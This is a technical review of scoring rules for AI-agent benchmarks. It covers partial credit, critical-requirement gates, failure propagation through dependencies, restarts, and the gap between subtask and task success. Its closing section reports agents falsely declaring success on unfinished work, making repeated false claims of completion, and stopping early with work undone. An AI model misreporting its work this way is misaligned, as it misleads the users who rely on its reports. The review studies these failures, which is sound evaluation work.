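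The two benchmarks also use the word "critical" differently. In *Mind2Web 2*, critical requirements are usually basic conditions, and an agent earns credit for progress on the non-critical ones. In PPT-Eval, critical requirements are the core of the task, and non-critical ones cover secondary matters such as keeping formatting consistent or leaving other slides unchanged. An agent that meets every critical requirement and none of the others would score 0 under gate-then-average and 0.7 under the softer rule.

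The table gives the score of the same sales report run under both rules, depending on which parts the designer marks as critical.

| Marked as critical | Gate-then-average | Softer penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d2 (removing duplicates) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| d2 and Data | 0 | 0 |
| Data only | 0 | 0.35 |
| Analysis only | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Data, Analysis and Report | 0 | 0.50 |

If d2 is critical, Data scores 0 under both rules. The total is then (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.33, or 0 if Data is also critical. The rules differ when Data is critical but neither of its leaves is. Data then scores 0.5, which is below 1, so gate-then-average gives the whole task 0. Under the softer rule, *C* is 0.5 and *N*, the average of Analysis and Report, is also 0.5, so the total is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35.

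Gandhi and colleagues make a small error in describing the *Mind2Web 2* gate. They say it closes when a critical child scores 0, but in the original formula it closes at any score below 1. The two rules give the same result for leaves that either pass or fail but not for a half-finished parent such as Data, so anyone who reimplemented the rule from the paper's description could get different scores.

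Marking Analysis as critical has opposite effects under the two rules. Under gate-then-average, the four totals drop out of the calculation because they all pass, and the score falls to 0.25, the average of Data and Report. Under the softer rule, Analysis becomes the core of the task, and the score rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.78. Moving a rubric from one benchmark to the other without changing the labels could therefore turn a poor score into a good one.

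Gandhi and colleagues checked their scores by having people create two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, with different amounts of progress. Ranking the attempts by score gave much the same order as the people's ranking, with a rank correlation (Kendall's *τ*) of 0.77. The scores were less accurate as absolute values. Every attempt with no progress scored 0 and 89% of the perfect attempts scored 1, but only 44% of those with some progress scored between 0 and 0.5, and 62% of those with significant progress scored between 0.5 and 1. The scores are probably good enough to compare agents on this benchmark, but a score of 0.6 does not reliably mean that an agent has done more than half the work. The check tested the rubrics, graders and formula together, so it does not show how much the softer formula contributed.

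The best agent that worked through PowerPoint's normal interface, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.57 and fully completed 45% of tasks. The same model averaged 0.81 and completed 62% when it edited the files with code. People averaged 0.90 and completed 80%.

### How much the rule changes real results

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) scores the same runs in four ways. Its benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has four to nine checkpoints, which are divided into steps, about 25 per task on average. The tree has the same shape as the one for the sales report, with checkpoints in place of Data, Analysis and Report.

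Let *C* be the number of checkpoints, and suppose an agent passes *k* of the *S* steps in each. The table lists the four measures from strictest to loosest, in Gill and colleagues' order. The last column shows the results of the best agent they tested, Perplexity's web browser Comet.

| Measure | Formula | Sales report | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if every step passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
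| Average successful checkpoints | checkpoints with every step passed / *C* | 0.33 | 35.4% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (*k*₁/*S*₁ + … + *k*ₙ/*S*ₙ) / *C*, with *n* = *C* | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| Step fraction | all steps passed / all steps | 0.71 | 64.7% |

The second measure scores each checkpoint as all-or-nothing, then averages the checkpoint scores. The third is the equal-weight tree, and the fourth is the flat average. Comet's work could accurately be described as 3% or 70% successful, depending on the measure.

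The first three measures are always in order from strictest to loosest, but the step fraction can be lower than the checkpoint fraction. In the overall results it was lower for all seven agent setups, so the agents tended to do worse on checkpoints with many steps. The sales report shows the opposite pattern because its largest group of leaves is the one that passes.

The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks higher. On the 25 document tasks, ChatGPT Atlas fully completed 22.3% of checkpoints and Claude Opus 4.7, using screenshots in a different harness, completed 21.3%. That gap is too small to show that Atlas is better, and Claude passed more of the steps, 49.0% compared with 40.6% for Atlas.

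*CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses the gate-then-average rule for a benchmark of 420 tasks that each involve several websites, and reports a similar reversal. On the tasks tested, Comet had by far the highest partial score, 48%, but fully completed only 6%. Manus, another commercial agent, had a partial score of 23% and completed 8%. Success rates varied by about two points between runs, so this difference is too small to conclude that Manus is better at finishing tasks. However, Comet earned twice as much partial credit as Manus without completing more tasks.

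Xu and colleagues used the same formula for CAP as *Mind2Web 2*, but the two benchmarks' partial scores aren't comparable. People averaged 79% on the *Mind2Web 2* tasks and 35% on the CAP tasks. Some of the difference comes from CAP's tasks, which involve many awkward controls and charts. Some may come from the choice of critical nodes. In CAP, a language model makes that choice and is told to mark requirements whose failure would invalidate later results. *Mind2Web 2* checked each script by hand and also made most source links critical. Scores from benchmarks that use a different formula, such as PPT-Eval, are even less comparable.

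Some evidence suggests that the rule often matters less than this. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored written answers with checklists, keeping the items and verdicts fixed and changing only how they were combined. They measured how often the better of two answers received the higher total score. With one language model as the judge, this happened 73.2% of the time with a flat weighted average and 72.6% with a tree. With another judge, the figures were 73.0% and 71.3%. Two more complicated weighting schemes also made little difference.

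This is good evidence that designers shouldn't spend too long on fine adjustments to weights. It is weaker evidence about critical requirements, because all the rules that Qian and colleagues compared were averages, and none let a single failure set the score to zero. They also tested the order of two answers, not the size of the scores. In the sales report, moving from a flat average to a tree lowers the score by 0.21, but it might lower the score of every other agent that made the same mistake by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

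### When to average and when to gate

The main argument for averaging is that, like other forms of partial credit, it separates agents with similar success rates. In PPT-Eval, two versions of the open model OpenCUA completed 28% and 24% of tasks, but their average scores of 0.42 and 0.36 show that the larger one also got further on the tasks it failed. Under a strict gate, an agent could get much better at most of a task and still score 0 because of one persistent mistake.

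The argument for gating is that people often can't use a partial result. One of Comet's slide decks in KNOWS scored 0.54 on the average checkpoint fraction and 0.59 on the step fraction, though it fully met only 14% of its checkpoints. Gill and colleagues judged the deck practically unusable because its layout was so messy. A gate on the layout would have given a score closer to how useful the deck was.

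Gating can also make a score more reliable. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a parent agent delegates subtasks and writes a weighted list of criteria for each one before the work starts. A copy of the same model later grades the result, and the grade serves as a training reward. If the child agent ran out of steps or produced nothing usable, the reward is zero regardless of the individual criteria. According to the paper, grading separate criteria on an unfinished attempt would add noise.

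Both arguments are sound, because averaging is better for tracking an agent's development and gating is better for deciding whether to rely on its work. But how well gating works depends on which requirements are treated as critical, and reasonable people can disagree about that. In the sales report, a company that wants a reliable conclusion should make removing the duplicates critical, while a researcher studying arithmetic has no reason to. If a benchmark publishes the result of every leaf, both can recalculate the score for their own purposes.

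## What happens to the score when an earlier subtask fails?

The scores in the previous section ignored prerequisites. Benchmarks can deal with failed prerequisites in four ways:

- They can grade every subtask on its own and ignore the prerequisites.
- They can count every subtask that depends on a failed one, directly or through other subtasks, as failed too.
- They can mark those subtasks as blocked, which records that the run gave them no fair test. A blocked subtask then either scores zero or drops out of the calculation.
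- They can restart the agent from a correct intermediate state, so that an earlier mistake cannot affect the next subtask.

### The sales report with failures passed on

In the sales report, the four regional totals and the conclusion (r1) all depend on removing the duplicate rows (d2), which the agent failed to do. If every subtask that depends on a failed one is also marked as failed, only d1, downloading the file, keeps its credit. The flat average falls from 5/7 to 1/7, and the equal-weight tree score falls from 0.50 to 0.17.

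| Policy | Leaves that earn credit | Flat average |
|---|---|---|
| Grade separately | d1, a1, a2, a3, a4 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Count as failed | d1 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Mark as blocked, score zero | d1 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| Mark as blocked, leave out | d1, out of d1 and d2 only | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Restart with a clean file after d2 | d1, a1, a2, a3, a4 and perhaps r1 | 5/7 or 6/7 = 0.71 or 0.86 |

The last row is a prediction, because only rerunning the agent would show whether it draws the right conclusion from correct totals.

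In a flat average, d2 has a nominal weight of 1/7, but once failures pass on it controls six of the seven leaves. Changing its weight would not alter that. Even if the designer gave d2 a weight of zero, failing it would still cost the agent all four totals and the conclusion. The most an agent can lose by failing leaf *j* is

loss from *j* = weight of *j* + total weight of all the leaves that depend on *j*

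This comes to 7/7 for d1, 6/7 for d2, 2/7 for each regional total and 1/7 for r1. A designer who sets weights by importance therefore also needs to check how much of the task depends on each leaf.

Marking d2 as a critical requirement has a different effect. The gate applies to everything under the same parent in the tree, so it cancels the credit for downloading the file, which the agent did correctly. The regional totals keep their credit because they belong to a different parent.

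Leaving blocked subtasks out of the score can reward an agent for failing early. Suppose a second agent removes the duplicates but gets all four totals wrong. All six leaves count and it passes two, so it scores 0.33, while the agent that never removed the duplicates scores 0.50.

### How quickly the scores diverge in a chain

Suppose a task is a chain of *n* subtasks, each dependent on the one before it. Suppose also that the agent passes each subtask's own check with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent across subtasks. If each subtask is graded separately, the expected score is *p*, regardless of the chain's length.

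When failures pass down the chain, subtask *k* earns credit only if the agent passes it and everything before it, which happens with probability *p*ᵏ. The expected score is the average of these probabilities. Multiplying their sum by (1 − *p*) cancels every term except the first and last, so for any *p* below 1,

expected score = (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ) / *n* = *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ) / (*n*(1 − *p*))

Strict success requires all *n* subtasks, so its probability is *p*ⁿ.

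| *p* | *n* | Graded separately | Failures passed on | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

On a chain of ten subtasks, the same agent could score 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.59 on another. The gap grows with the length of the chain because the expected number of credited subtasks levels off at *p*/(1 − *p*), which is nine when *p* is 0.9. Once that number has levelled off, doubling the length of the chain roughly halves the same agent's score.

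The expected score also depends on the shape of the graph. If the agent had a 90% chance of passing each leaf in the sales report, its expected score with failures passed on would be 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a chain of seven, because a mistake in one regional total doesn't affect the other three. The chance of strict success is 0.48 in both cases, since both need all seven leaves. Passing failures on never changes strict success, and neither does the choice of aggregation rule.

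These figures assume that an earlier mistake does not change the chance of passing a later check. Whether that holds depends partly on how the designer writes the checks.

### What a separate grade rewards

A step can be correct given its inputs and still be useless for the final result. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes this problem in written reasoning, where a model may correctly simplify an expression that it copied wrongly two steps earlier. The paper avoids judging such steps by discarding everything after the first error. This keeps the labels clear but removes any evidence of how well the model performs on later steps.

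When subtasks are graded separately, a step that correctly uses a wrong earlier result still gets credit if the check tests only the method, as it does for the regional totals in the sales report. If a stricter check compares the result with the true value, the earlier mistake can lower the score even without a special rule for earlier failures.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) gives agents 97 analyses of biological data, divided into 662 subtasks. An agent receives one subtask at a time and works from its own earlier answers. The task score is the plain average of the subtask scores, but the graders use the stricter kind of check, comparing each answer with a fixed key, so a sound calculation based on a wrong earlier answer can still lose marks.

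All 14 combinations of model and harness scored lower on subtasks that depended on earlier ones. Inherited mistakes would produce this pattern, but dependent subtasks also come later in the session and may be harder. The agents never received the correct earlier answers for comparison, so the lower scores don't prove that mistakes carried over.

Checks against the true value can also show that a failed prerequisite did not affect a later result. If the duplicate rows in the sales report affected only regions 1 and 2, the totals for regions 3 and 4 would be correct. Counting every dependent leaf as failed would give no credit for those two totals, even though an arrow in the graph means only that a mistake could spread.

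Chen and colleagues build the dependencies into the checks. They tested this on the housing task in MAC-Bench, which has separate goals for allocation, finance, appointments and handover. Starting from a correct result, they changed a household's flat but left the old flat in the handover record. The handover goal failed and the other three passed, for a score of 75%. When they updated the handover record, the score returned to 100%.

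Chen and colleagues also removed whole records. Removing the allocation record made the appointments goal fail too, but removing the finance or appointments record left the other goals before the handover intact. With this approach, an agent keeps credit for work that a mistake did not affect. The approach also depends on careful checks. The test showed that the handover check could overlook missing records, and Chen and colleagues had to correct it.

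### WebArena-Pro: dependent criteria count as failed

*WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted websites. Each task has a short list of human-written criteria. Some concern actions, such as whether the agent viewed a certain chat history, and others concern outcomes, such as whether a file exists and contains the right information. The criteria form a dependency graph. The partial score is an unweighted average of the criteria, but a criterion counts as failed if any of its prerequisites fails, even if its own check passes. *Mind2Web 2* applies a similar rule to the ordered children of its sequential nodes.

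GPT 6.1 Sol in the Codex harness and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code tied for the highest success rate, 62.3%, with partial scores of 75.0% and 73.5%, respectively. Since every success contributes a full score, their failed tasks must have averaged about 34% and 30%. Across the five strongest agent setups, 375 of the 633 failed runs earned some credit.

The other 258 failed runs scored zero, though in some of them the agent may have met criteria that depended on one it failed. *WebArena-Pro* reports no scores without the dependency rule, so it is unknown how much the rule lowered the scores. The effect is probably limited, because a sample of 50 tasks had about 130 criteria, or two to three each, so long chains of dependencies are unlikely.

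The rule makes sense when the later result is worthless without the earlier one, but it is harder to defend when the prerequisite is an action. Suppose a designer made viewing the chat history a prerequisite for writing the correct meeting time in a file. An agent that found the time elsewhere would lose credit for both subtasks, even though the user would have the correct file. The graders reduce this risk by sending most criteria that fail an automatic check to a language model, which can recognize an unexpected solution.

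Grading errors also spread under this rule. The language model's grades matched human grades on 89.5% of criteria. If it wrongly marks a prerequisite as failed, the agent also loses credit for everything that depends on that prerequisite. The same error would affect only one criterion if each were graded separately.

### SaaSBench: blocked checks still score zero

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build 30 complete business systems, such as a help desk or an online shop, from long requirements documents. The tests consist of 5,370 checks joined by 6,167 prerequisite links. The grader runs the checks in dependency order. When a prerequisite fails, it labels the later check "skipped dependency" instead of failed, but still gives it no points.

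A skipped check has the same effect on a task's score as a failed one, because the score is the points earned divided by the maximum for the whole task, and a skipped check earns none. Ren and colleagues say that skipping checks prevents one basic error from being penalized repeatedly, but this is true only of the diagnosis, not the score. Developers can use the "skipped" label to see that 50 missing features may have one cause.

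The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 20.68%. To find out why scores were so low, Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the systems that two agents had built. In 63.5% of them, the software never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it could be opened but lacked much of its structure. Only 3.8% got far enough that incomplete business rules were the main problem.

The researchers conclude that the agents' main limitation is setting up a working system, not writing advanced business logic. The claim about setup is well supported, since setup clearly stopped most attempts. But the results don't show that the agents are better at business logic, because it can't be properly tested in software that never runs. An agent that is also poor at business logic would produce much the same results. To find out, the researchers would need to give agents a working setup and test the later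 parts from there.

### CEGame-Bench: separating the agent's faults from the test's

A check can also be blocked because the test itself went wrong. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Code to Playable Systems*, make this distinction in CEGame-Bench, where agents build 50 games from empty projects and design documents. A hidden evaluation program plays each game and performs an average of 47 leaf checks per task. Each leaf ends in one of six states:

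| State | Effect on the score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Full weight | The game does what the document requires |
| Observed failure | Zero | The evaluator sees the game break the requirement |
| Product blocked | Zero | The game itself prevents the evaluator from reaching the test |
| Set-up failed | Left out | The evaluator could not prepare the test |
| Observer failed | Left out | The evidence is missing or contradictory because of the evaluator |
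| Inconclusive | Left out | The evidence is insufficient either way |

If a level never loads because of the agent's code, the checks inside it score zero. If a fault in the test is the cause, those checks are left out of the calculation so that the agent doesn't lose points for the researchers' mistakes. Leaving them out in both cases would let an agent raise its score by breaking the levels it had built badly.

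Exclusions can be abused or overused, so the benchmark limits them. The evaluator tries another route before it excludes a check. If a second run still leaves more than 10% of a category's weight unjudged, the evaluator reports that category as inconclusive instead of scoring it. In practice, exclusions removed at most 2.9% of the total weight with any of the five game engines.

The design also limits how far a failure spreads. Every game must provide an interface that lets the evaluator read the game's state and load a later state directly. If the second level is broken, the evaluator can still load and test the third, so the agent fails only the checks that depend on the second. Many checks require the interface itself, and an agent whose game lacks one fails all of them. The interface worked in 94% of the projects that agents delivered.

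To test whether a failure affected the score on unrelated checks, Dong and colleagues made four broken copies of a working version of each game, with faults in compilation, feedback to the player, a move between levels, or saved progress. For each fault, they listed in advance which checks it should affect. The evaluator detected all 200 faults, and the score from the checks not listed moved by no more than 2.0 points out of 100.

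This is good evidence that the rule works as intended, and few benchmarks test their scoring so directly. The compilation faults are a poor test of containment, though, because a game that won't compile fails nearly everything. Agents may also produce messier faults than the ones the researchers planted.

The results show why a contained score needs a strict measure beside it. Agents earned an average of about 92% of the points for integration, which covers whether the project builds and opens. But the evaluator could play through to the ending in only 16% of runs, and 4% of the games were fully solved. A game can pass most of its checks in levels that the evaluator opens directly, yet be impossible to finish because one door between levels doesn't work.

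Containing an early failure also makes it possible to measure later skills, which SaaSBench could hardly do. The most common weakness in the lowest-scoring third of results was that much of the game was missing. In the middle third it was the rules of play, and in the top third it was restarting, saving and moving between parts of the game.

### DRBench Pro: a partial discount

A benchmark can also reduce the credit for later work without removing it. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for research reports. It builds trees of linked Wikipedia topics, up to three links deep, and turns each link into a question about whether the report covers that relationship. Its 144 research tasks average 306 questions each. Unlike the trees in the previous section, which have checks only at the leaves, these have one at every node below the root.

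For a node *v*, let *x*(*v*) be 1 if the report covers the relationship and 0 if it does not. At a leaf, the breadth score *B* and the depth score *D* both equal *x*(*v*). Higher up,

*B*(*v*) = 0.6*x*(*v*) + 0.4 × (average *B* of the children)

*D*(*v*) = 0.25*x*(*v*) + 0.75*d*(*v*) × [*η* + (1 − *η*)*x*(*v*)]

where *d*(*v*) is a weighted average of the children's depth scores. The highest score has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, so a report can score well by following a few lines of research a long way. The same weights combine the main branches into the depth score for the task, while breadth is their plain average. The overall score is √(breadth × depth).

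The parameter *η* sets how much credit passes up through a node that the report misses. If the report covers the node, the square bracket equals 1 and everything below the node keeps its full credit. If not, the bracket equals *η*, which Huang and colleagues set at 0.75, so the credit from below falls by a quarter. Setting *η* to 1 would remove this discount, and setting it to 0 would block all credit from below the missed node.

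Suppose a report covers the first and third relationships in a single chain of three but misses the second. The third node has a depth of 1, the second has 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.56, and the first has 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.67. The chain would score 0.81 with no discount and 0.25 with full blocking. The discount is mild enough that a report missing only the first relationship scores higher (0.56) than one missing only the last (0.44).

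Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports on depth to see which version best matched human judgement. They then compared the experts' ranking of the six reports on each topic with the formula's ranking. Agreement, measured by Kendall's *τ*, was 0.727 with the partial discount, 0.668 with no discount and 0.653 with full blocking.

This favours the middle option only slightly, because a difference of 0.06 in *τ* amounts to about five of the 180 pairs of reports (15 for each of 12 topics) changing order. The choice also has little effect on how agents rank. When Huang and colleagues changed *η* to 0.5 or 0.9, at most one of the 120 pairs of agents swapped places on depth.

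A partial discount suits research reports because a reader can learn something from a detail even if the report omits the topic that leads to it. But in the sales report, a total that counts some sales twice is wrong, and it would be odd to call it three-quarters useful.

### Restarting from a correct state

To restart an agent, the tester replaces its failed result with a correct one and lets it attempt the next subtask. This is the most direct way to find out whether the agent could have done the later work. *ChemArgus* (2026) does this with chemistry questions, having a model answer each one either from its own earlier answers or from the correct result of the preceding step.

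*ASCENT* (2026), a test of medical diagnosis in stages, gave OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, either the correct conclusion from the previous stage or the model's own. Answers were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing answers. The model's score fell from 0.74 with the correct conclusion to 0.10 with its own at the second stage, and from 0.82 to 0.03 at the third. It made an error in 275 of the 305 cases and recovered in none of them.

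The third stage was one of the model's best when it was given correct inputs, but its scores on its own inputs alone would suggest it had almost no ability there. A scoring rule that passes an earlier failure on to later subtasks would hide that ability in the same way. The restarted scores may be somewhat too high, because a correct earlier conclusion can reveal part of the next one. Neither test involves agents that use tools, but the same comparison would work for them.

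Restarts are harder to arrange for agents. The tester needs a correct state for every point where the agent might restart, and each state has to fit the agent's own work. A tester can easily supply a clean sales file, but replacing one faulty part of a large program is much harder because a correct part from someone else's design may not fit the rest.

As a compromise, agents in *OmicsBench* learn when an answer is wrong and can make up to three attempts. The benchmark then restores the files from the best attempt before the next subtask. This raised the highest average score from 0.57 to 0.67. Even after three attempts, however, only 22% to 34% of the subtasks in Shaked and Nagisetty's analysis reached the pass mark of 0.7, so many agents continued from an answer that was still wrong.

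A restart also prevents an agent from noticing and repairing its own mistake, which people need it to do on long tasks. *SecondChance* (2026) tests this ability by restoring the situation immediately after an error, with the mistake still in place, and letting the agent continue. In the sales report, the agent would return to the file with the duplicate rows, and the test would check whether it removes them before calculating the totals.

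## Why do agents finish most subtasks and still fail the task?

Under strict success, a single failed check fails the whole task, so an agent can complete most subtasks and still score zero. Several benchmarks report both subtask scores and completed tasks for the same runs. These results show how large the gap between the two is and give some evidence about its causes.

### How large is the gap?

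*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on hospital administration, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment or appealing a refused claim. The agent works across simulated versions of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. The 135 tasks contain 1,698 subtasks, about 13 each, and a task counts as complete only if every subtask passes.

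| Agent | What it sees | Subtasks passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, benchmark's harness | Text list of the page's buttons and fields | 89.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's computer-use tools | Screenshots | 78.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's computer-use tools | Screenshots | 82.8% | 26.7% |

The first row gives the best result, but hospital software often doesn't provide the kind of list used there. Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) describes a drop of almost 50% from subtasks to tasks, but it compares GPT-5.4's 82.8% on subtasks with Claude's 36.3% on tasks. When each model's subtask score is compared with its own task score, using screenshots, the gap is 42 percentage points for Claude and 56 for GPT-5.4.

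These models are no longer current. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 as completing 51.9% of tasks. Anthropic ran those tests in its own setup and warns that its results aren't directly comparable with the published ones.

Some gap between subtask and task success is unavoidable when a task has 13 chances to fail. The independence baseline estimates the size of that gap by multiplying the subtask success rates. The gap also depends on how an agent's failed subtasks are distributed across tasks. In the screenshot tests, the results for each type of subtask imply that GPT-5.4 failed about 245 subtasks across 99 failed tasks, and Claude failed about 297 across 86. GPT-5.4 failed fewer subtasks but more tasks because it averaged about 2.5 failed subtasks per failed task, compared with Claude's 3.5.

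Agents also fail some types of subtask much more often than others. Both agents passed about 96% of the checks on finding information, which make up a quarter of the total. On final actions, such as submitting a form or sending a fax, Claude passed 71% of the checks and GPT-5.4 passed 66%. Nearly every task has at least one of these final-action checks. An agent that prepares a request but doesn't submit it can therefore still earn most of the subtask credit.

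### How Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench grades a task

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 46 long tasks to complete from the command line, such as repairing a program that analyses climate data, reproducing a published experiment or playing a long game. When the run ends, a grader inspects the files and programs the agent has left behind and scores each subtask from 0 to 1. The task score, *R*, is a weighted average of these scores, as in PaperBench, with equal weights unless the designers give the final goal more. Some subtasks are pass or fail, while others can earn partial credit, for example when a reproduced measurement is close to the correct value. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests, which use harder inputs than the examples the agent can see.

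In the main results, a task passes if *R* is at least 0.95, though a stricter count requires exactly 1. Under the 0.95 threshold, an agent could fail one of 20 equally weighted subtasks completely and still pass the task.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* keeps the original tasks, fixes defects in some tasks and graders, and adds 31 tasks. It also grades each run every 30 minutes. The table uses figures from the October 2026 revision of the first paper, which differ from those in early reports.

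| | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 | 77 |
| Models | 17 | 15 |
| Time limit | 90 minutes | 3 hours |
| Best model | Grok 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Its mean score | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Tasks it passed at 0.95 | 28.3% | 48.1% |
| Tasks it passed at 1 | 19.6% | 42.9% |
| Runs by all models that passed at 0.95 | 6.4% | 16.8% |

The tasks, models and time limits all changed between versions, so the higher scores don't measure how much agents improved.

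The clearest evidence of a gap between partial and full success comes from 30 of the new tasks, called reconstruction tasks. The agent must write a program that behaves like an existing one whose code it can't see. It gets examples of the original's behaviour in six situations, and the grader tests the agent's program in three others. Across all models, the average score on these tasks is 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. If every pass earned full marks, the failed attempts must have averaged about 0.55 with partial credit.

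Partial credit is based on six successive stages, which the paper doesn't list, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.55 means the program works in most situations or only runs and produces output in the right format.

### Near-misses and timeouts

In the first version, only a minority of the runs that failed had completed most of the work. About a quarter of failed runs scored at least 0.5. Of all 782 runs, 50 passed with a score of at least 0.95, 90 were near-misses that scored from 0.75 up to 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05.

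For some models, the near-misses are still informative. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five near-misses, the best of which scored 0.94.

Most failed runs ran out of time. Li and colleagues found that 518 of 660 (79%) were still going at the 90-minute limit. The paper's other totals imply 732 failed runs, which would lower the share to 71%. Most of the timed-out runs were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model.

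Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is managing a long task within a time limit, rather than carrying out individual steps. Results from version 2.0 partly support this. With three hours available, 42% of successes came after the first hour and 21% after the second. Among runs graded at 30 minutes, the mean score rose from 0.29 at that time to 0.43 at the end.

About 800 runs used all three hours and still failed. On nine tasks, no model scored above 0.2, so the agents were missing more than a final step. Eight of those tasks involved finding and repairing faults in an analysis program.

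Some timeouts also reflect slow responses rather than poor planning. Hunyuan hy4 took 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 seconds for MiniMax M3. Its successful runs took a median of 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68, but its median success came after two hours. A one-hour limit would have moved it from fourth place to ninth.

### Stopping early and claiming success

In the first version of the benchmark, agents ended 124 of the failed runs themselves. Fourteen of those runs scored at least 0.75, and Li and colleagues call these fourteen runs false finishes. They argue that agents overestimate how much they have completed and check their work too little before stopping.

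That is plausible, but 14 runs is a small sample, and seven of them came from a single task. In that task, seven different models stopped working on a set of legal cases with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87. They may all have missed the same hidden requirement. Stopping can also be reasonable given the evidence an agent has, because most of the credit depends on tests it can't see.

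*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents falsely claim success. It tests agents on office work across 47 simulated business apps. Shepard and Salimans both work at Zapier, a company that connects business software. Claude Opus declared success in 72% of the runs it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Agents often handled only part of a list, such as some of 12 emails, and then reported the whole job as done. They rarely reached the 50-step limit, so they usually had steps left to check their work.

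Repeated claims of completion in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* are harder to interpret. The median time to a first claim was seven minutes for GPT-6 Astra and eight for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks they never solved, Astra averaged 24 claims, Sol 17, and MiniMax M3 58. Across all models, 92% of claims came from runs that never passed.

The harness checks each claim that the task is complete and resumes the run if the work fails, so the agent loses little by making a claim and learns whether to continue. A run ends as soon as a claim passes, but a failed run can produce dozens of claims. Suppose an agent solves five tasks out of ten with its first claim and makes 24 false claims on each of the others. Then 120 of its 125 claims, or 96%, come from failed runs, even though it solved half the tasks.

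An agent's first claim to have finished is better evidence than later ones because the grader hasn't yet given it any feedback. Seven minutes is early for GPT-6 Astra, whose median successful run took 24 minutes. Letting agents resume after a false claim may also raise their scores. An agent that would have handed in unfinished work after seven minutes learns that something is wrong and gets almost three more hours to fix it. Most users have no hidden grader to tell the agent that its work is wrong.

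### SkillHorizon: what happens as the workload grows

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, measured how the gap changes as tasks get larger. They built seven simulated businesses, covering finance, equipment maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research, documents and manufacturing. A program assembles each task from modules. A module is a piece of work with required inputs, required outputs and a completion check. Modules affect one another in several ways:

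- **Outputs:** One module may need a result from another, such as a factory order that uses parts from an earlier order. These links form a dependency graph.
- **Shared resources:** Modules may draw on the same repair crews, spare parts or freight capacity.
- **Updates:** Something may change during the run, such as a carrier withdrawing from a route. The agent must then revise the affected plans and keep the valid ones.

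To make a task larger, the program adds modules and links them to the existing ones. A rule-based solver then completes the task, which confirms that it is possible. The solver's run also provides the measure of workload. If it makes *R* tool calls, then

workload = the sum, over all *R* calls, of (tokens in the call + tokens in the reply)

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 1,050 tasks fall into five equal groups, with workloads from at most 64,000 tokens to about a million. Each agent can make as many tool calls as the solver did, plus extra calls equal to half the number the solver spent on business actions.

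Local-goal completion is the share of a task's subtasks that pass at the end, averaged over all tasks. A subtask might be one page, one booking or one repaired device, depending on the business. To complete the whole task, an agent must meet every local goal and some further requirements, such as delivering the freight or publishing the accounts. An agent can therefore meet every local goal and still fail the task.

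The table shows the average for the five models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Workload, up to | Local goals completed | Tasks completed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K tokens | 90.4% | 75.5% | 15 |
| 128K | 80.0% | 55.7% | 24 |
| 256K | 71.0% | 43.7% | 27 |
| 512K | 57.5% | 33.6% | 24 |
| 1M | 46.8% | 22.3% | 24 |

The gap between subtask and task completion widens at first but then stays between 24 and 27 points. Beyond 128K tokens, both fall at roughly the same rate. The share of runs that completed less than a quarter of their local goals rose from 2.3% for the smallest tasks to 47.1% for the largest. On very large tasks, many agents fail because they leave most of the work undone.

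A task's size alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will fail. Grok 4.6 completed every document task in every group, including tasks with up to 105 linked pages. But no model completed any of the research or manufacturing tasks in the largest group.

Many agents stopped long before they had to. Liu and colleagues found that, among failed runs that ended with a final answer from the agent, 2.4% in the smallest group and 54.0% in the largest had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left. The harness asked agents to confirm that they wanted to stop, yet only 169 of the 2,826 failed runs used up their allowance.

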